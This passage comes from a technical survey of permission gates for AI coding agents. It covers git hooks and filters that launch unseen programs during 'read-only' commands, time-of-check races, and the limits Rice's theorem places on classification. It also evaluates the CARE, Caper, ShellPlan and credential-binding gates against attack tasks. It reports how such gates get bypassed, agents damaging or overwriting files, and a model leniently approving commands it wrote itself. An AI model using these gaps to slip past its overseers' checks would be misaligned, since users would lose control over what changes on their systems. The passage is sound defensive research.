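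It matters whether a "read-only" label comes from the model, the tool's provider or the gate, because each bases it on different information. The model labels an action according to what it was trying to do, though its description may be inaccurate. The tool's provider should know how the tool normally behaves. The gate usually relies on a list that somebody compiled from manuals and experience, on the assumption that git behaves as it does with ordinary settings.

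## Hooks, configuration and other effects that are not in the command

Git's settings can name other programs for git to start. A gate can therefore parse "git diff" exactly as Bash does, correctly find it on a list of read-only commands, and still allow a program that isn't named in the command to run. This is usually neither a mistake nor an attack, since the user may have installed the program so that git would start it.

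### Programs that git starts for its users

The way Git compares photos is a harmless example. When a photo in a project changes, "git diff" normally reports only that two binary files differ. Git's manual page on attributes suggests naming a text converter in the settings, such as exif, a program that prints the information stored with a photo. "git diff" then runs exif on both versions and compares the text. Because conversion can be slow, Git can also save the converted text in the repository for reuse. With these settings, a programmer who runs "git diff" to look at a change also starts another program and may store new data, but the text of the command is the same.

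Git's manual pages describe several kinds of helper program.

| Kind of program | An ordinary use | When git may start it |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | Checking file names before git saves a new version | At fixed points in git's work, a few of them during "git status" |
| Content filter | Indenting code consistently, or encrypting files for storage | When git stores a file, restores it or checks whether it has changed |
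| Text converter | Showing a photo's details as text | When git displays changes |
| External comparison program | Showing changes in a different format | When git displays changes |
| Pager | Scrolling through long output | When git prints to a terminal |

A hook is a program that another program is configured to run at a given point in its work. Most Git hooks run during operations that obviously change something, such as saving a version or sending it to a server. But Git's manual page on hooks describes two that can run during commands that seem only to read. One gives Git a list of the files that may have changed, so that it doesn't have to check every file in a large project. The other runs when Git writes its index, as "git status" sometimes does.

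An administrator can choose these programs for a whole computer, a user can choose them for all their own projects, and anyone who can write to a project's ".git" folder can choose them for that project. A project's author normally can't choose them for people who download it, because "git clone", the usual command for downloading a project, doesn't copy settings or hooks. For this reason, Git's manual describes it as generally safe to clone an untrusted project and look through it with "git log". A project can include a file that names a filter for certain files, but git looks up the program for that name in the settings. If the settings don't define one, git by default leaves the files unchanged. The same command on identical project files can therefore start a filter for one developer and not for another.

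People may also receive a repository in a zip file or use one on a shared drive, and its settings come with it, as Nieder (2017) notes in *Security of .git/config and .git/hooks*. Stolee (2022), in *What is Git's Security Boundary?*, adds the case of a project that contains a second repository among its ordinary files. The second repository's settings take effect for someone working inside the second repository's folder.

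Stolee calls the ability to run outside programs a key feature for customising git, and describes two views of how secure git should be. In the first, git must be secure against other machines on a network but can trust whatever is already on the disk. In the second, users expect git commands to be as safe as a text editor. A gate that runs "git diff" without asking for approval relies on the second view, but many of git's features depend on the settings on the disk being trustworthy.

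Since version 2.54, users can also define hooks in git's configuration instead of placing each one in a special folder. GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026) shows a command that lists the hooks for a given event and the configuration level where each one is defined. This list could help a gate determine which hooks might run, but it doesn't cover filters or text converters.

Git isn't unusual in this respect. Joshi mentions a tool for managing server clusters that runs a program named in its configuration, even when the user only asks to read something.

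### Environment variables, folders and the search path

A program's behavior can also depend on information that is in neither its command nor the project's files. According to Git's manual, environment variables can determine which pager git uses and where it finds its component programs. Git starts a pager only if its output goes to a terminal, and a harness usually captures the output instead. A developer who runs the agent's command by hand may therefore start a pager that the agent's run would not.

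A command's effect can also depend on the current folder. "git status" reports on whichever project it finds there, and the folder can determine which settings apply. Nieder gives the example of perf, a Linux tool that measures how fast programs run. It used to read settings from the current folder, but now reads only the user's settings and the system's.

Environment variables can make a git command act on a different repository from the one in the folder where it runs. When git starts a hook, it sets variables that identify the current repository so that git commands in the hook can find it. If the hook moves to another project's folder and runs a git command there, those variables can still direct the command to the first repository. Git's manual therefore says that such hooks should clear these variables first.

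A shell usually finds a program by searching for its name in a list of folders, called the search path, and using the first match. On a computer with two versions of Python, "python report.py" may run either one, depending on the order of the folders. GitHub's *Git security vulnerabilities announced* describes a fault, since fixed, in which a search for a helper program could pick a file of the same name inside the project. The gate Li designed guards against this by rejecting any program in the project folder, but that also blocks tools that a project legitimately installs there.

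### What the gate examined, and when

A gate can take some of this into account by examining the state as well as the text. Let σ₀ be the state at the time of the check, σ₁ the state when the command runs, and v(σ) the part of the state that the gate examines. The decision then depends on s and v(σ₀), but the effect is Eff(s, σ₁). Suppose the gate is right that s would have no prohibited effect in σ₀. The same is certain to be true in σ₁ if

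v(σ) includes everything in the state that determines whether s has a prohibited effect, and

v(σ₁) = v(σ₀).

The command "cp draft.txt final.txt" creates final.txt if it doesn't exist and normally replaces its contents if it does. If the policy permits creating files but not overwriting them, a gate that checks whether final.txt exists can correctly allow or block the command, because the effect depends on state that the gate can read.

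A gate that doesn't check the folder can't determine what the command will do, because that depends on what the folder contains. The same is true of "git diff" if the gate doesn't read the settings that name exif.

Even a gate that checks the right location can miss an overwrite if files change between the check and the command. For example, it may find no final.txt and allow the command, but a program that synchronises files with a colleague's computer may create final.txt before cp starts, so the command overwrites the colleague's file. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

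The interval may be a few milliseconds, but it can be much longer when a gate escalates to a person. Joshi found that four of the five harnesses tested wait for an answer without any time limit, so an approval may rely on a check the gate made long before. A harness can shorten the interval, but not remove it, by repeating the check after the approval. Li's gate checks again just before each program starts.

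Li goes further for files that the gate writes itself. The gate opens the file, examines what it has opened, and only then changes it, so replacing a folder in the meantime can't redirect the write. In a 1,000-round test, another program kept swapping a folder in the project for a link to a place outside it. No write landed outside the project, but most of the gate's failures were crashes. In 741 rounds, it hit an unhandled error because the folder disappeared in the middle of a check. The check made on opening the file rejected only 15 rounds.

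Git opens its settings itself, so the gate can't protect them in this way. Instead, while git is running, Li forbids other parts of the same command from writing a file or starting a program whose behaviour the gate has no specification for. The rule doesn't cover an editor, a second agent or other software on the computer, so it depends on none of them changing the settings at the wrong moment.

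### Four conditions for a version-control read

Joshi lists four conditions under which a harness may treat a status or log command as read-only and run it without asking:

1. No option in the command points the tool to a different folder or configuration.
2. The command does not also change the current folder.
3. The command does not first create files of the kind in which the tool stores its own data.
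4. Neither the current folder nor any folder above it contains the files of a bare repository (one that consists only of git's own data) or a link to a repository that nobody has verified.

A gate can check the first three conditions from the command text, but it has to look at the disk to check the fourth. The conditions are meant to stop a project from making a "read-only" command run a program that the project chose. They do not cover the settings of an ordinary repository, so a gate that relies on them trusts those settings. This trust is reasonable after a normal clone, but less so if the repository arrived with its settings already in place.

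Joshi says the drawback is more approval requests, and the ban on changing folders could cause many of them. In the recorded sessions of one agent that Li studied, all 345 commands began by changing to the project folder. Li's gate, which does not track folder changes, approved none of the 108 read-only steps it was tested on from those sessions. A harness that followed Joshi's conditions would have to request approval for every git read this agent made. To catch excessive caution, Joshi recommends testing that the harness requests approval in a folder built to look suspicious, but runs a status command in a normal repository without asking.

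The four conditions are part of a more general rule that the harness may run a command without asking only if it interprets every character exactly as every shell it supports would. Joshi built the harness and reports that it does not yet meet this rule. The paper gives only the verdict for such failures, so readers can't tell which commands the harness misinterpreted. These failures also affect the four conditions, because a gate that misparses a command may check them against the wrong text.

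### A list of permitted settings

In 2017 Nieder proposed that git ignore any repository setting that was not on a list of safe ones. Jeff King, another git developer, replied that "a ton" of settings could start programs, so anyone who tried to mark the unsafe ones would probably miss some. King thought a list of safe settings was better, but warned that restricting what a repository can set would affect many people.

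Five years later, Stolee suggested letting a repository choose only among well-known tools and programs that the user or administrator had already approved. Projects could still use different helpers. But the change would break the existing hook system, and Stolee doubted that developers could ever be sure they had covered every way git starts a program.

Li puts the list in the gate instead of in git. Before starting git, the gate reads the settings of the project's repository and any repositories nested inside it, and escalates the command if it finds a setting that is not on the list. The list leaves out settings for hooks, filters, text converters and external comparison programs, among others. It also automatically excludes settings added in later versions of git, such as the new ones for defining hooks in version 2.54, whereas a list of dangerous settings would need an update to catch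 them.

The list is only useful if the settings on it are harmless, so Li tested 85 of them with nine git subcommands and recorded every program that started. None of the 765 runs, enough for one per pairing of setting and subcommand, started an outside program. The tests cover single settings thoroughly, but they can't rule out an effect that appears only when two settings are combined or when a setting has a value Li didn't try. They also used git 2.43, and a later version could give an old setting a new function. Testing the list was still worthwhile, because Li's reviews of earlier versions of the gate had found 14 security faults, one of which allowed a filter for large files to start.

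The gate trusts the user's own settings, the computer's settings, inherited environment variables and programs outside the project. If the user has configured exif as a text converter, "git diff" will still start it, and Li's guarantee explicitly allows for such helpers. An approval therefore rules out only programs started by the repository's settings, not those started by the user's.

The check interrupts ordinary work in any project whose own settings define a filter or a hook, because the gate then escalates even "git status". Li's results suggest that this is uncommon. The gate escalated 221 read-only steps in 60 recorded sessions. Folder changes or a line-numbering program missing from the gate's list caused 198 of these, so settings caused at most 23. But the sessions ran in copies of open-source projects prepared for benchmarks, and a company that relies heavily on filters could have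 many more interruptions.

### Git's ownership check

When a user runs a git command, git searches the current folder and then the folders above it for a repository. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) explains that, on a computer with several users, somebody could place a repository in a shared folder above another person's files, and git would use that repository's settings when the other person ran a command. Since April 2022, git has stopped the search where the owner of the folders changes, unless the user has listed an exception.

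According to its documentation, Git accepts exceptions only from protected configuration, which includes the user's and the administrator's settings but not the repository's. Otherwise an untrusted repository could exempt itself. A user can also switch the check off entirely.

The check assumes that the owner of a folder is responsible for the settings in it. This often isn't true of a repository from an archive, because extracted files normally belong to the person who extracted them. The check also can't distinguish a user's changes from those of an agent running under the same account.

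Git's ownership check also interrupts people who share a repository, which Stolee considers perfectly valid. They have to list the repository as an exception, and Stolee points out that this may mean they trust everyone with access to it "in perpetuity", or only that they need to use it today although somebody else owns it. Git treats both the same. If an attacker later takes over one colleague's account, they can use the shared settings to get into the others' accounts.

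### Asking whether to trust a folder

Coding agents have their own hooks and settings, and a project can include files that define them. Under Joshi's rule, nothing defined in these files may run or grant the agent any permission until the user says they trust the folder. The rule passed its tests in Joshi's harness. It assumes the user can judge the folder when prompted, which may be before they have read any of the files.

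Until the person agrees, the project's shared hooks and permission rules have no effect. Someone who relied on those rules gets an approval request for each command the rules would have allowed. Agreeing stops these requests by activating the permission rules, but it also activates the hooks.

The answer can also go out of date, since a project's files keep changing after the person agrees. Joshi describes storing a hash of the hook configuration so that the harness can detect a change and ask again. But the hash doesn't cover the scripts the configuration names. If someone edits a script after the person trusts the folder, the harness runs the new version without asking, which Joshi lists as an unsolved problem. Including the scripts in the hash would help, but every routine edit would then trigger a new question, and the hash would still miss any other programs the scripts start.

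A trust prompt also has to control what the harness does without a request from the model. Li found that one shipped coding agent ran a git status check at startup, before the model's first turn. The check started a filter named in the repository's settings, outside the sandbox, in a folder the user had not trusted. The model had not requested anything, so there was no tool call for the gate to check or for a tool-call log to record.

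## How much can be known about an effect before the command runs

A gate could not always determine what a command would do, even if it could read everything the command's effect depends on, including every setting, hook and script. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, meaning a property that some programs have and others don't.

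### Rice's theorem applied to commands

A shell command can start any program, including one the agent has just written. A gate that classified every command correctly would therefore have to classify every program correctly.

"Writes nothing outside this folder" is a property of behaviour, because it depends on what a program does when it runs and not on how its text looks. It is also non-trivial, because a program that prints the date has the property and one that saves a file to the desktop doesn't. So no procedure can decide for every command whether it writes outside the folder.

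Rice's theorem is about the results that programs calculate, not the files they write, but the reasoning carries over. Take any program p that only calculates and never writes a file, and consider a command with two steps:

    run p until it finishes
    save a file outside the folder

This command writes outside the folder if and only if p finishes. A gate that classified all such commands correctly could therefore determine, for any p, whether p ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

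The proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so an exhaustive check would eventually end, but there are far too many states for the check to be useful. A time limit helps more, because running a command for two minutes, preferably on a copy, shows whether it writes outside the folder in that time.

### Over-allowing and escalating

The theorem rules out a procedure that gives a correct yes or no for every command, but a gate can also escalate. If it allows only commands it can show to be harmless and escalates the rest, it may be right about every command it allows.

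Such a gate will escalate infinitely many harmless commands. If it escalated only a finite number, somebody could add those to a list of permitted commands and get the perfect classifier that the theorem rules out. There is also no best possible gate, because a longer list would always improve it. But as with the equivalence of grammars, a result about all cases doesn't show how hard the ordinary ones are, and most of what an agent runs in a day may be easy to classify.

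A gate's designer has to choose between allowing too many commands and escalating too many to a person. Escalation is only useful if the person pays attention, and people often don't. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Automatic approval of the agent's actions contributed to the problem in 80 of them, and a filter that judged a command's text instead of its effect contributed in 52. People report failures but not uneventful use, so these counts can't show how often either approach goes wrong.

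### Approximating the effect from the text

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that estimates from a command's text whether the command is dangerous. "Dangerous" is a different label from "write", but a gate could estimate either in much the same way.

CARE first rewrites the command into a standard form, for example by removing an outer command that only passes text to another shell. It runs nothing while doing this. It then gives the result four scores between 0 and 1. These depend on the kind of program the command starts, the files and folders it names, whether it matches any of 139 patterns of risky commands, and its structure, such as one command nested inside another. The total is

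score = 0.3 × program + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure.

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. Between these thresholds, it blocks the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough on its own. Otherwise, it consults a language model instructed to answer "dangerous" when in doubt.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a programmer copies a build folder to another machine. The command scores 0.40 because the program transfers data over a network, 0.75 because it matches a pattern for transfers between machines, and 0 for path and structure. The combined score is 0.345, just below the threshold for an automatic block. The language model classified the command as safe, and CARE allowed it.

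The main test used 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe. Most came from public collections of attack tests and everyday shell commands, and Liu and colleagues chose 42 themselves. They tuned the thresholds on 1,313 other commands and kept all variants of a template in the same set. CARE caught 167 of the dangerous commands (75.9%) and blocked three safe ones (0.9%). It took 2.3 milliseconds per command on average, on a server with four high-end graphics processors. 23 of the commands reached the language model. Without the model, CARE caught the same dangerous commands, blocked six safe ones, and took about a third of a millisecond per command.

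False alarms are easier to avoid on some commands than on others. CARE blocked between 8% and 13% of the safe commands in further samples, some of which Liu and colleagues had selected because they looked dangerous.

Adding the language model clearly made CARE worse in another test. Liu and colleagues had a model write 600 commands in response to requests for attacks, and ran them in a container. Without any gate, 449 succeeded. With CARE's rules alone, 224 succeeded, and with the language model added, 315 did. Liu and colleagues think a plausible explanation is that the model was judging commands it had written itself. A model's review of an action it proposed is probably less useful than it seems.

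CARE evaluates each command separately, without the user's request or the conversation, so it can miss harm caused by a combination of commands that each look safe. Liu and colleagues say it only partly reduces risk, and they recommend also using a sandbox and checks after execution.

CARE can't judge what a script will do if the command only names the script. Wu and colleagues tested this with 102 small projects in which a routine request starts a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file. Each project has a harmless twin with the same request and command but different tool code. CARE blocked the command in two of the 102 damaging projects and in two of the harmless twins. It couldn't distinguish a project from its twin because the text it examined was identical.

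### An illustration with 1,000 commands

Even a low rate of wrongly blocking safe commands can produce many mistaken blocks if most commands are safe. Liu and colleagues estimate that if 1% of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would catch 76 of them, miss 24 and block about 90 safe ones, so more than half of its blocks would be mistakes.

The following illustration applies this to the label "read". The commands are invented. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 commands, of which 50 write something and 950 harmlessly read. The gate labels a command "read" and runs it, or else escalates it to a person. If the gate misses a share m of the writes and wrongly flags a share f of the reads, then

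false "read" entries in the log = 50 × m

harmless commands that reach a person = 950 × f.

The error rates in the table come from Liu and colleagues, who measured them for CARE's rules, without the language model, at two settings of the lower threshold. The rates measure how well CARE recognises danger, so the illustration uses them only as example values.

| | Threshold 0.15 | Threshold 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
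| Share of writes missed (m) | 24.09% | 3.18% |
| Share of reads flagged (f) | 1.82% | 23.10% |
| False "read" entries in the log | 12 | 2 |
| Harmless commands that reach a person | 17 | 219 |
| All commands that reach a person | 55 | 267 |

At the higher threshold, the log has 945 lines marked "read", and 933 of them (98.7%) are correct. That figure should be compared with the 95% that a gate would get right by marking every command "read" without examining it. The log also records nearly a quarter of the writes as reads, so an overseer who uses it to find out what the agent changed would miss them.

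Lowering the threshold removes ten of the twelve false entries but adds 202 interruptions, or about 20 for each entry removed. Four out of five requests would then be for harmless commands. If the person approved them all without looking, the log would still be more accurate, because escalated writes aren't labeled "read", but the files would be no safer.

Real errors would also be less evenly spread than this. A gate with fixed rules makes the same mistake each time the same command comes up, so the twelve false entries could all come from one command that the agent runs twelve times.

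### Restricting commands to known forms

One way to avoid guessing a command's effect is to have the gate allow only commands whose effects someone has specified in advance. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a harness with a default list of 13 read-only commands, such as `ls`, `cat` and `git status`, that can run without approval. All other shell commands go through an approval step.

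If the specifications are correct, a gate of this kind produces no false "read" entries. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the gate never has to classify an arbitrary program. A list of names alone is not such a specification, because it doesn't cover arguments, settings or what counts as a change.

The list's other drawback is that it leaves out many commands. In the illustration, if the list covered 70% of the 950 harmless commands, the remaining 285 would still go to a person, more than at either of CARE's thresholds. A longer list would help only up to a point. The same harness's tool description recommends the shell for running tests and builds, which are not on the list. Nobody could write a general specification for them, because running a project's tests means running whatever code the project contains. Coding agents do this routinely, and Rice's theorem applies to it.

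### Rehearsing the command in a disposable copy

A system can run a command where it does no lasting harm and look at what changed, instead of predicting the effect. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) does this for scripts that people write themselves. One example is a script meant to sort photos into folders by year. The script's writer forgets to create the folders, so the script renames each photo to a bare year, such as "2019", and a second photo from that year would replace the first. No photos are lost, because the script runs on an overlay, a layer that shows the real files but stores all changes separately. The technique comes from an earlier tool called try, which runs a single command this way, lists the files it changed, and offers to apply the changes.

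Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that does this for agents:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and records the programs that start, the files they use and any attempts to connect.
3. It reduces the recording, typically about 60 kilobytes, to a report of about one kilobyte.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request and allows or blocks the command.
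5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changed container and gives the output to the agent. If not, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

Caper does not rerun an allowed command, so it keeps the changes from the run that the model assessed. A system that first ran the command on a copy of the files and then on the real ones would rely on both runs having the same effect.

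Wu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the command "make clean && make", which normally deletes old build results and rebuilds the program. A file in the project, the Makefile, defines what "clean" deletes. In one of their two example projects, it deletes a folder of build results, and in the other it deletes the source code and the project's history. The reports for the two projects differ even though the commands are identical.

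They also used the 102 projects and their twins to compare observed effects with predicted ones. A language model made the predictions by reading the command and any scripts it led to, up to three levels deep.

| What the approving model received | Projects damaged | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
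| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without any approval, 71.6% of the projects were damaged. The damage rates of 3.9% and 7.8% differ by only four projects, so prediction and observation were about equally good at preventing damage. Prediction was much worse at clearing harmless commands. When the tool was a compiled program with no source code available, the approving model blocked every harmless twin because the predicting model had nothing to read.

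Observing an effect also doesn't settle whether the user wanted it. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes and shows them to the agent, which can undo them. In their own tests, the agent undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks. In Wu and colleagues' larger test, 35.3% of the projects were still damaged when the agent finished. That comparison somewhat understates the protection YoloFS offers, because it keeps the changes apart until the user has reviewed them. But it suggests that the agent that proposed a command is not the best judge of its effects.

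Caper's rehearsal adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, and the approving model typically takes another three seconds. That is over a thousand times as long as CARE takes on average, but still short compared with waiting for a person.

### Sent messages and imperfect copies

Restoring a snapshot brings back files, but it can't recall an email that is already on somebody else's computer. For such cases, *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) proposes carrying out an opposite action where one exists, such as shutting down a rented server that the agent has just started. Many actions have no opposite. A recipient can't unread a message, and Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent can't unread a password. Their file system therefore asks the user before it permits access to sensitive files.

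Rehearsing a command with network access can send messages before anyone has approved them. Caper prevents this by switching the network off, but the command may then behave differently than it would in a real run. Suppose a command downloads a list of customers and then deletes local records that are not on the list. Without a network, the download fails and the command may stop before it deletes anything. Wu and colleagues suggest a substitute server that records requests and returns placeholder answers. The command would then continue, but it would use an invented list to decide which records to delete.

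The copy can differ from the original in other ways too. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a shell that takes requests in ordinary language, also uses overlays, and notes that an overlay does not apply changes to certain special files, such as those that control settings of the running system. If a later step depends on the new setting, the rehearsal will differ from a real run. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that the state of a sandbox includes the memory of running programs as well as files. If a system restores only the files, a running program may keep using file contents that no longer exist.

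A command's effect can also depend on when it runs. A command that deletes files older than 30 days may delete nothing today and many files next week. Caper's approval is sound for today's run because Caper keeps exactly the result it examined, but that approval doesn't justify permanent permission for the command.

Some effects occur only after the rehearsal ends. If a command installs a git hook, the report will list one new file, but the hook's effects will be visible only when git runs it. Wu and colleagues instruct the approving model to look out for such delayed effects. If the agent triggers the hook later, Caper will observe that run too, but if a person triggers it by using git, the hook will run without a rehearsal.

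## Running exactly what was approved

Caper keeps the changes from the run it examined, so the user gets the effect it approved. Most gates decide before anything has run, so they have no result to keep, but they can still make sure that the action they approved is the one that runs.

Binding an approval means ensuring that the object the gate judged is the object the machine executes, with no component reinterpreting it in between. Instead of judging parse(s) and then sending the text s to a shell, a gate that binds its approvals would compute

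P = compile(s),

decide on P, and run P. The text plays no further part after the first step, so the gate and the shell can't disagree about it.

If the gate and the executor are part of one program, the gate can pass the executor the structure it checked. If they are separate, the approval has to identify the action. With only a yes or no, the executor could act on something other than what the gate checked, as happened in XML signature wrapping.

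### A plan instead of a command line

The gate that Li designed, called ShellPlan, hands over the structure. Suppose an agent wants the first five lines of a report that contain the word "total":

    grep total report.txt | head -n 5

ShellPlan handles the command as follows:

1. It compiles the text into a plan. This plan has two steps, grep with the arguments "total" and "report.txt", and head with the arguments "-n" and "5". The output of grep becomes the input of head. ShellPlan supports only a strict part of Bash and escalates any command that uses other features.
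2. It checks the plan against the policy. Every program must be permitted, including programs in nested commands. Under a read-only policy, a command can redirect output only to /dev/null, a special file that discards whatever it receives.
3. It compares each program's arguments with a positive specification, which lists the options the program may receive and limits how many file names it may take. If git is in the plan, ShellPlan also checks the repository's settings.
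4. When it runs the plan, it fills in variables and file-name patterns, then checks the resulting arguments again. Otherwise, a variable's value could add an argument that the specification excludes.
5. It starts each program through the operating system and passes it the finished list of arguments. The operating system does not split words or interpret quotation marks, and no shell runs at any point. ShellPlan carries out two very simple commands, echo and pwd, itself.

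ShellPlan never changes the user's sandbox settings, so a mistaken approval can't also remove restrictions that might limit the damage.

The specifications cover 20 common programs. Like the list of permitted git settings, they exclude whatever their designer never thought about.

Li's earlier prototype, which lacked the specifications, shows why they are necessary. It allowed 32 of 55 test commands in which a permitted program's arguments caused a prohibited effect. The gate and Bash parsed these commands identically, so a correct parse is not enough, even if nothing reinterprets it afterwards.

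### Two theorems and their assumptions

Li proves two theorems about a formal model of ShellPlan. The single-interpretation theorem covers what ShellPlan itself starts. If it can't compile a command, or the policy rejects the plan, it starts none of the command's programs and opens none of its output files. If the policy accepts the plan, every program that ShellPlan starts is a step of the plan that passed the final checks, and no part of the original text reaches a shell. (In either case, ShellPlan may run a few fixed probes of its own, such as one that lists git's settings.)

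The theorem does not guarantee that the plan matches Bash's interpretation of the command. If ShellPlan misreads a command, it executes the same misreading that it checked. The agent may get a wrong result, but the mistake doesn't let an unapproved program run.

The effect-containment theorem covers what programs do after they start, and it applies only if every program in the plan has a specification. When that condition holds, every process is a step of the plan, one of the probes, or a helper that trusted settings call for. Apart from what those helpers write, the only files that change are output files the policy permits, temporary files the sorting program creates, and git's index when "git status" or "git diff" refreshes it.

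This theorem depends on two assumptions:

- The inherited environment variables, and the settings and programs outside the project folder, are trustworthy.
- Each specified program behaves as its specification describes. Given permitted arguments, it writes no files beyond the exceptions above, starts other programs only where trusted settings call for them, and interprets its options as the specification does.

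The theorem depends mainly on its assumption about program behaviour. It shows that a whole plan, including its nested parts, behaves as expected if each program in it does, but it can't show that an individual program such as grep behaves as expected.

Li tested part of this assumption. Many options take the next word as their value. If a specification is wrong about whether an option does this, the gate and the program will interpret the same words differently. Li tried 1,213 options on the installed programs and found no disagreements, although an earlier round had found nine. The result applies only to the versions tested, so someone would have to repeat the tests when those programs change.

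A policy can also permit programs that have no specification, such as the test runner pytest. ShellPlan still starts exactly the approved program with the approved arguments, but the containment theorem doesn't cover what that program then does.

### Attacks and ordinary work with ten models

Li ran ten language models on 19 tasks under each of four arrangements, for 760 runs in total. Nine of the tasks contained an attack aimed at a prohibited effect, and the other ten were harmless. Nobody was available to approve commands, so an escalated command failed, though the agent could try a different one.

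| | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 62 | 93 | none |
| Gate from a shipped coding agent | 56 | 84 | 2.11 milliseconds |
| Language model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6.06 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 milliseconds |

No attack succeeded in 90 runs, but the 95% confidence interval for the success rate still extends to 4.1%. A larger test of 250 attack runs also produced no successes with ShellPlan, compared with 146 without a gate, although Li ran the two setups in separate batches. The person who designed the gate also designed these tests, so the tests may miss the same problems the gate does.

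With ShellPlan, the models completed 19 fewer harmless tasks than they did with no gate, and most of that loss came from the smaller models. The six frontier models completed 56 of 60 tasks, down from 60, and the four smaller models completed 18 of 40, down from 33.

Four of the ten harmless tasks deliberately called for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, such as the tilde that stands for the user's home folder. ShellPlan escalated the first command in all 40 of these runs. The agents still completed 25 of them by rewriting the command or using another tool. Frontier models did so in 20 of 24 runs and the smaller models in 5 of 16. The frontier models completed every run of the six ordinary development tasks, so how much the restricted shell hinders an agent depends heavily on whether the model can find another way to write a command.

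### Does the plan do what Bash would have done?

An agent writes commands assuming Bash will run them, so a replacement has to produce the same results. Li replayed 48 recorded sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. ShellPlan admitted 343 of the 456 read-only steps, or 75.2%. Li then removed repeated commands and compared ShellPlan with Bash in the same state. This gave 343 comparisons, coincidentally the same number, and all of them matched exactly in output, error messages and exit status.

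The perfect score doesn't cover the sessions in which every command began by changing folder. ShellPlan admitted none of their 108 read-only steps, so there was nothing to compare. Li suggests having the compiler track the current folder.

A third workload was NL2Bash, a collection of shell commands with descriptions in English. ShellPlan admitted 434 of 1,523 commands, and one of them exposed a real error:

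    echo "hello world" | echo test=$(cat)

Bash prints "test=hello world", but ShellPlan printed only "test=" because it gave the nested cat command an empty input instead of the text from the first echo. Before the test, Li had predicted no mismatches, and reports that this one disproved the prediction. The command had no prohibited effect, but an agent could have based its next decision on the wrong output. ShellPlan reported no error, so neither the agent nor an overseer would have had an obvious reason to doubt the output.

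### Credentials that work once

ShellPlan can pass its plan on directly because it does both the checking and the execution. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes an approval that can be passed between separate components. Its gate checks typed actions instead of command text. A typed action is a structure with named fields, such as the operation, its target and its arguments.

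An agent can submit a typed action directly, which leaves no shell syntax to parse. If it submits a command, a component called the realiser converts the command into a typed action. The realiser marks constructs it can't resolve, such as several programs connected by pipes, as undecidable instead of guessing. For the rest, the gate follows any links to find each target's real location, and judges the action partly by which zone of the file system the target is in.

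When the gate approves an action, it issues a credential that the executor can use only once. The credential specifies the operation, the paths, the full argument list, a hash of the content, and the device and inode numbers, which the operating system uses to identify a file regardless of its name. If the gate approves deleting "old.log" and another program then replaces it with a different file of the same name, the path still matches but the inode number normally doesn't, so the credential fails.

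The credential thus ties an approval to both the request and a small part of the state. That part includes the objects the action names but not, for example, the settings that might make one program start another.

Jing tested the gate on a fixed table of 61 cases, with and without a declaration of the files each action was meant to affect, and every decision was correct. This result is weak evidence on its own, because an author can adjust rules until they pass a fixed table. So Jing also made 50 deliberate changes to the gate's logic and checked whether the tests detected them. They detected 46. Three of the other four revealed missing test cases, such as a declared path that passes through a link. Whether the tests detected the remaining change depended on which files were in the test folder, and deleting one decoy file changed the result.

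Jing also ran 65 scripts, eight of them harmless, with and without the gate. Of the other 57, 25 had a prohibited effect without the gate. When the gate could block scripts, none had a prohibited effect, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. In this test, the gate stopped a script only on "deny" and let it continue on "ask". Stopping on "ask" as well blocked all eight harmless scripts, because the gate returned "ask" for comments and other standard lines at the top of each file. With those lines removed, the stricter rule blocked no harmless scripts.

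These results mainly concern the gate's judgement. The gate examined the text of scripts that a shell then ran, so the experiment did not test whether the same structure was both approved and executed. Separate, much smaller tests covered the credentials, with 12 self-tests and a set of 13 cases. The 13 cases showed that two layers of the system were binding different things.

Typed actions can also be misinterpreted. Jing found that the two components producing them, one from commands and one from structured requests, assigned different roles to the same field. As a result, the same request received opposite decisions depending on whether it arrived as a command or a structured request. Naming the fields removes ambiguity about where a word begins and ends, but the components still need a shared definition of each field.

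The gate's model covers only the file system, so it can miss a network request. The gate checks each statement in a sequence separately, without using variables set in earlier statements. It can recognise a renamed program from a hash of its contents, but only if someone maintains a list of known programs. The monitoring also failed to attribute a change in the files in 3 of 117 runs. Jing wrote the rules, the test cases and the deliberate changes, and acknowledges that all three may share a blind spot.

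The system also has to read its whole ledger of issued credentials to verify one. This took about 19 milliseconds with 10,000 entries, and the time grew almost in proportion to the number of entries. Jing expects that keeping a processed copy of the ledger in memory would largely fix the slowdown, but has not built this.

### A standard form for equivalent requests

A credential tied to exact arguments is awkward if the same request can arrive in several forms. For example, two agent frameworks may use different names for the same operation or order its fields differently. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) proposes converting every request to a canonical action form, which is the same for all requests that mean the same thing.

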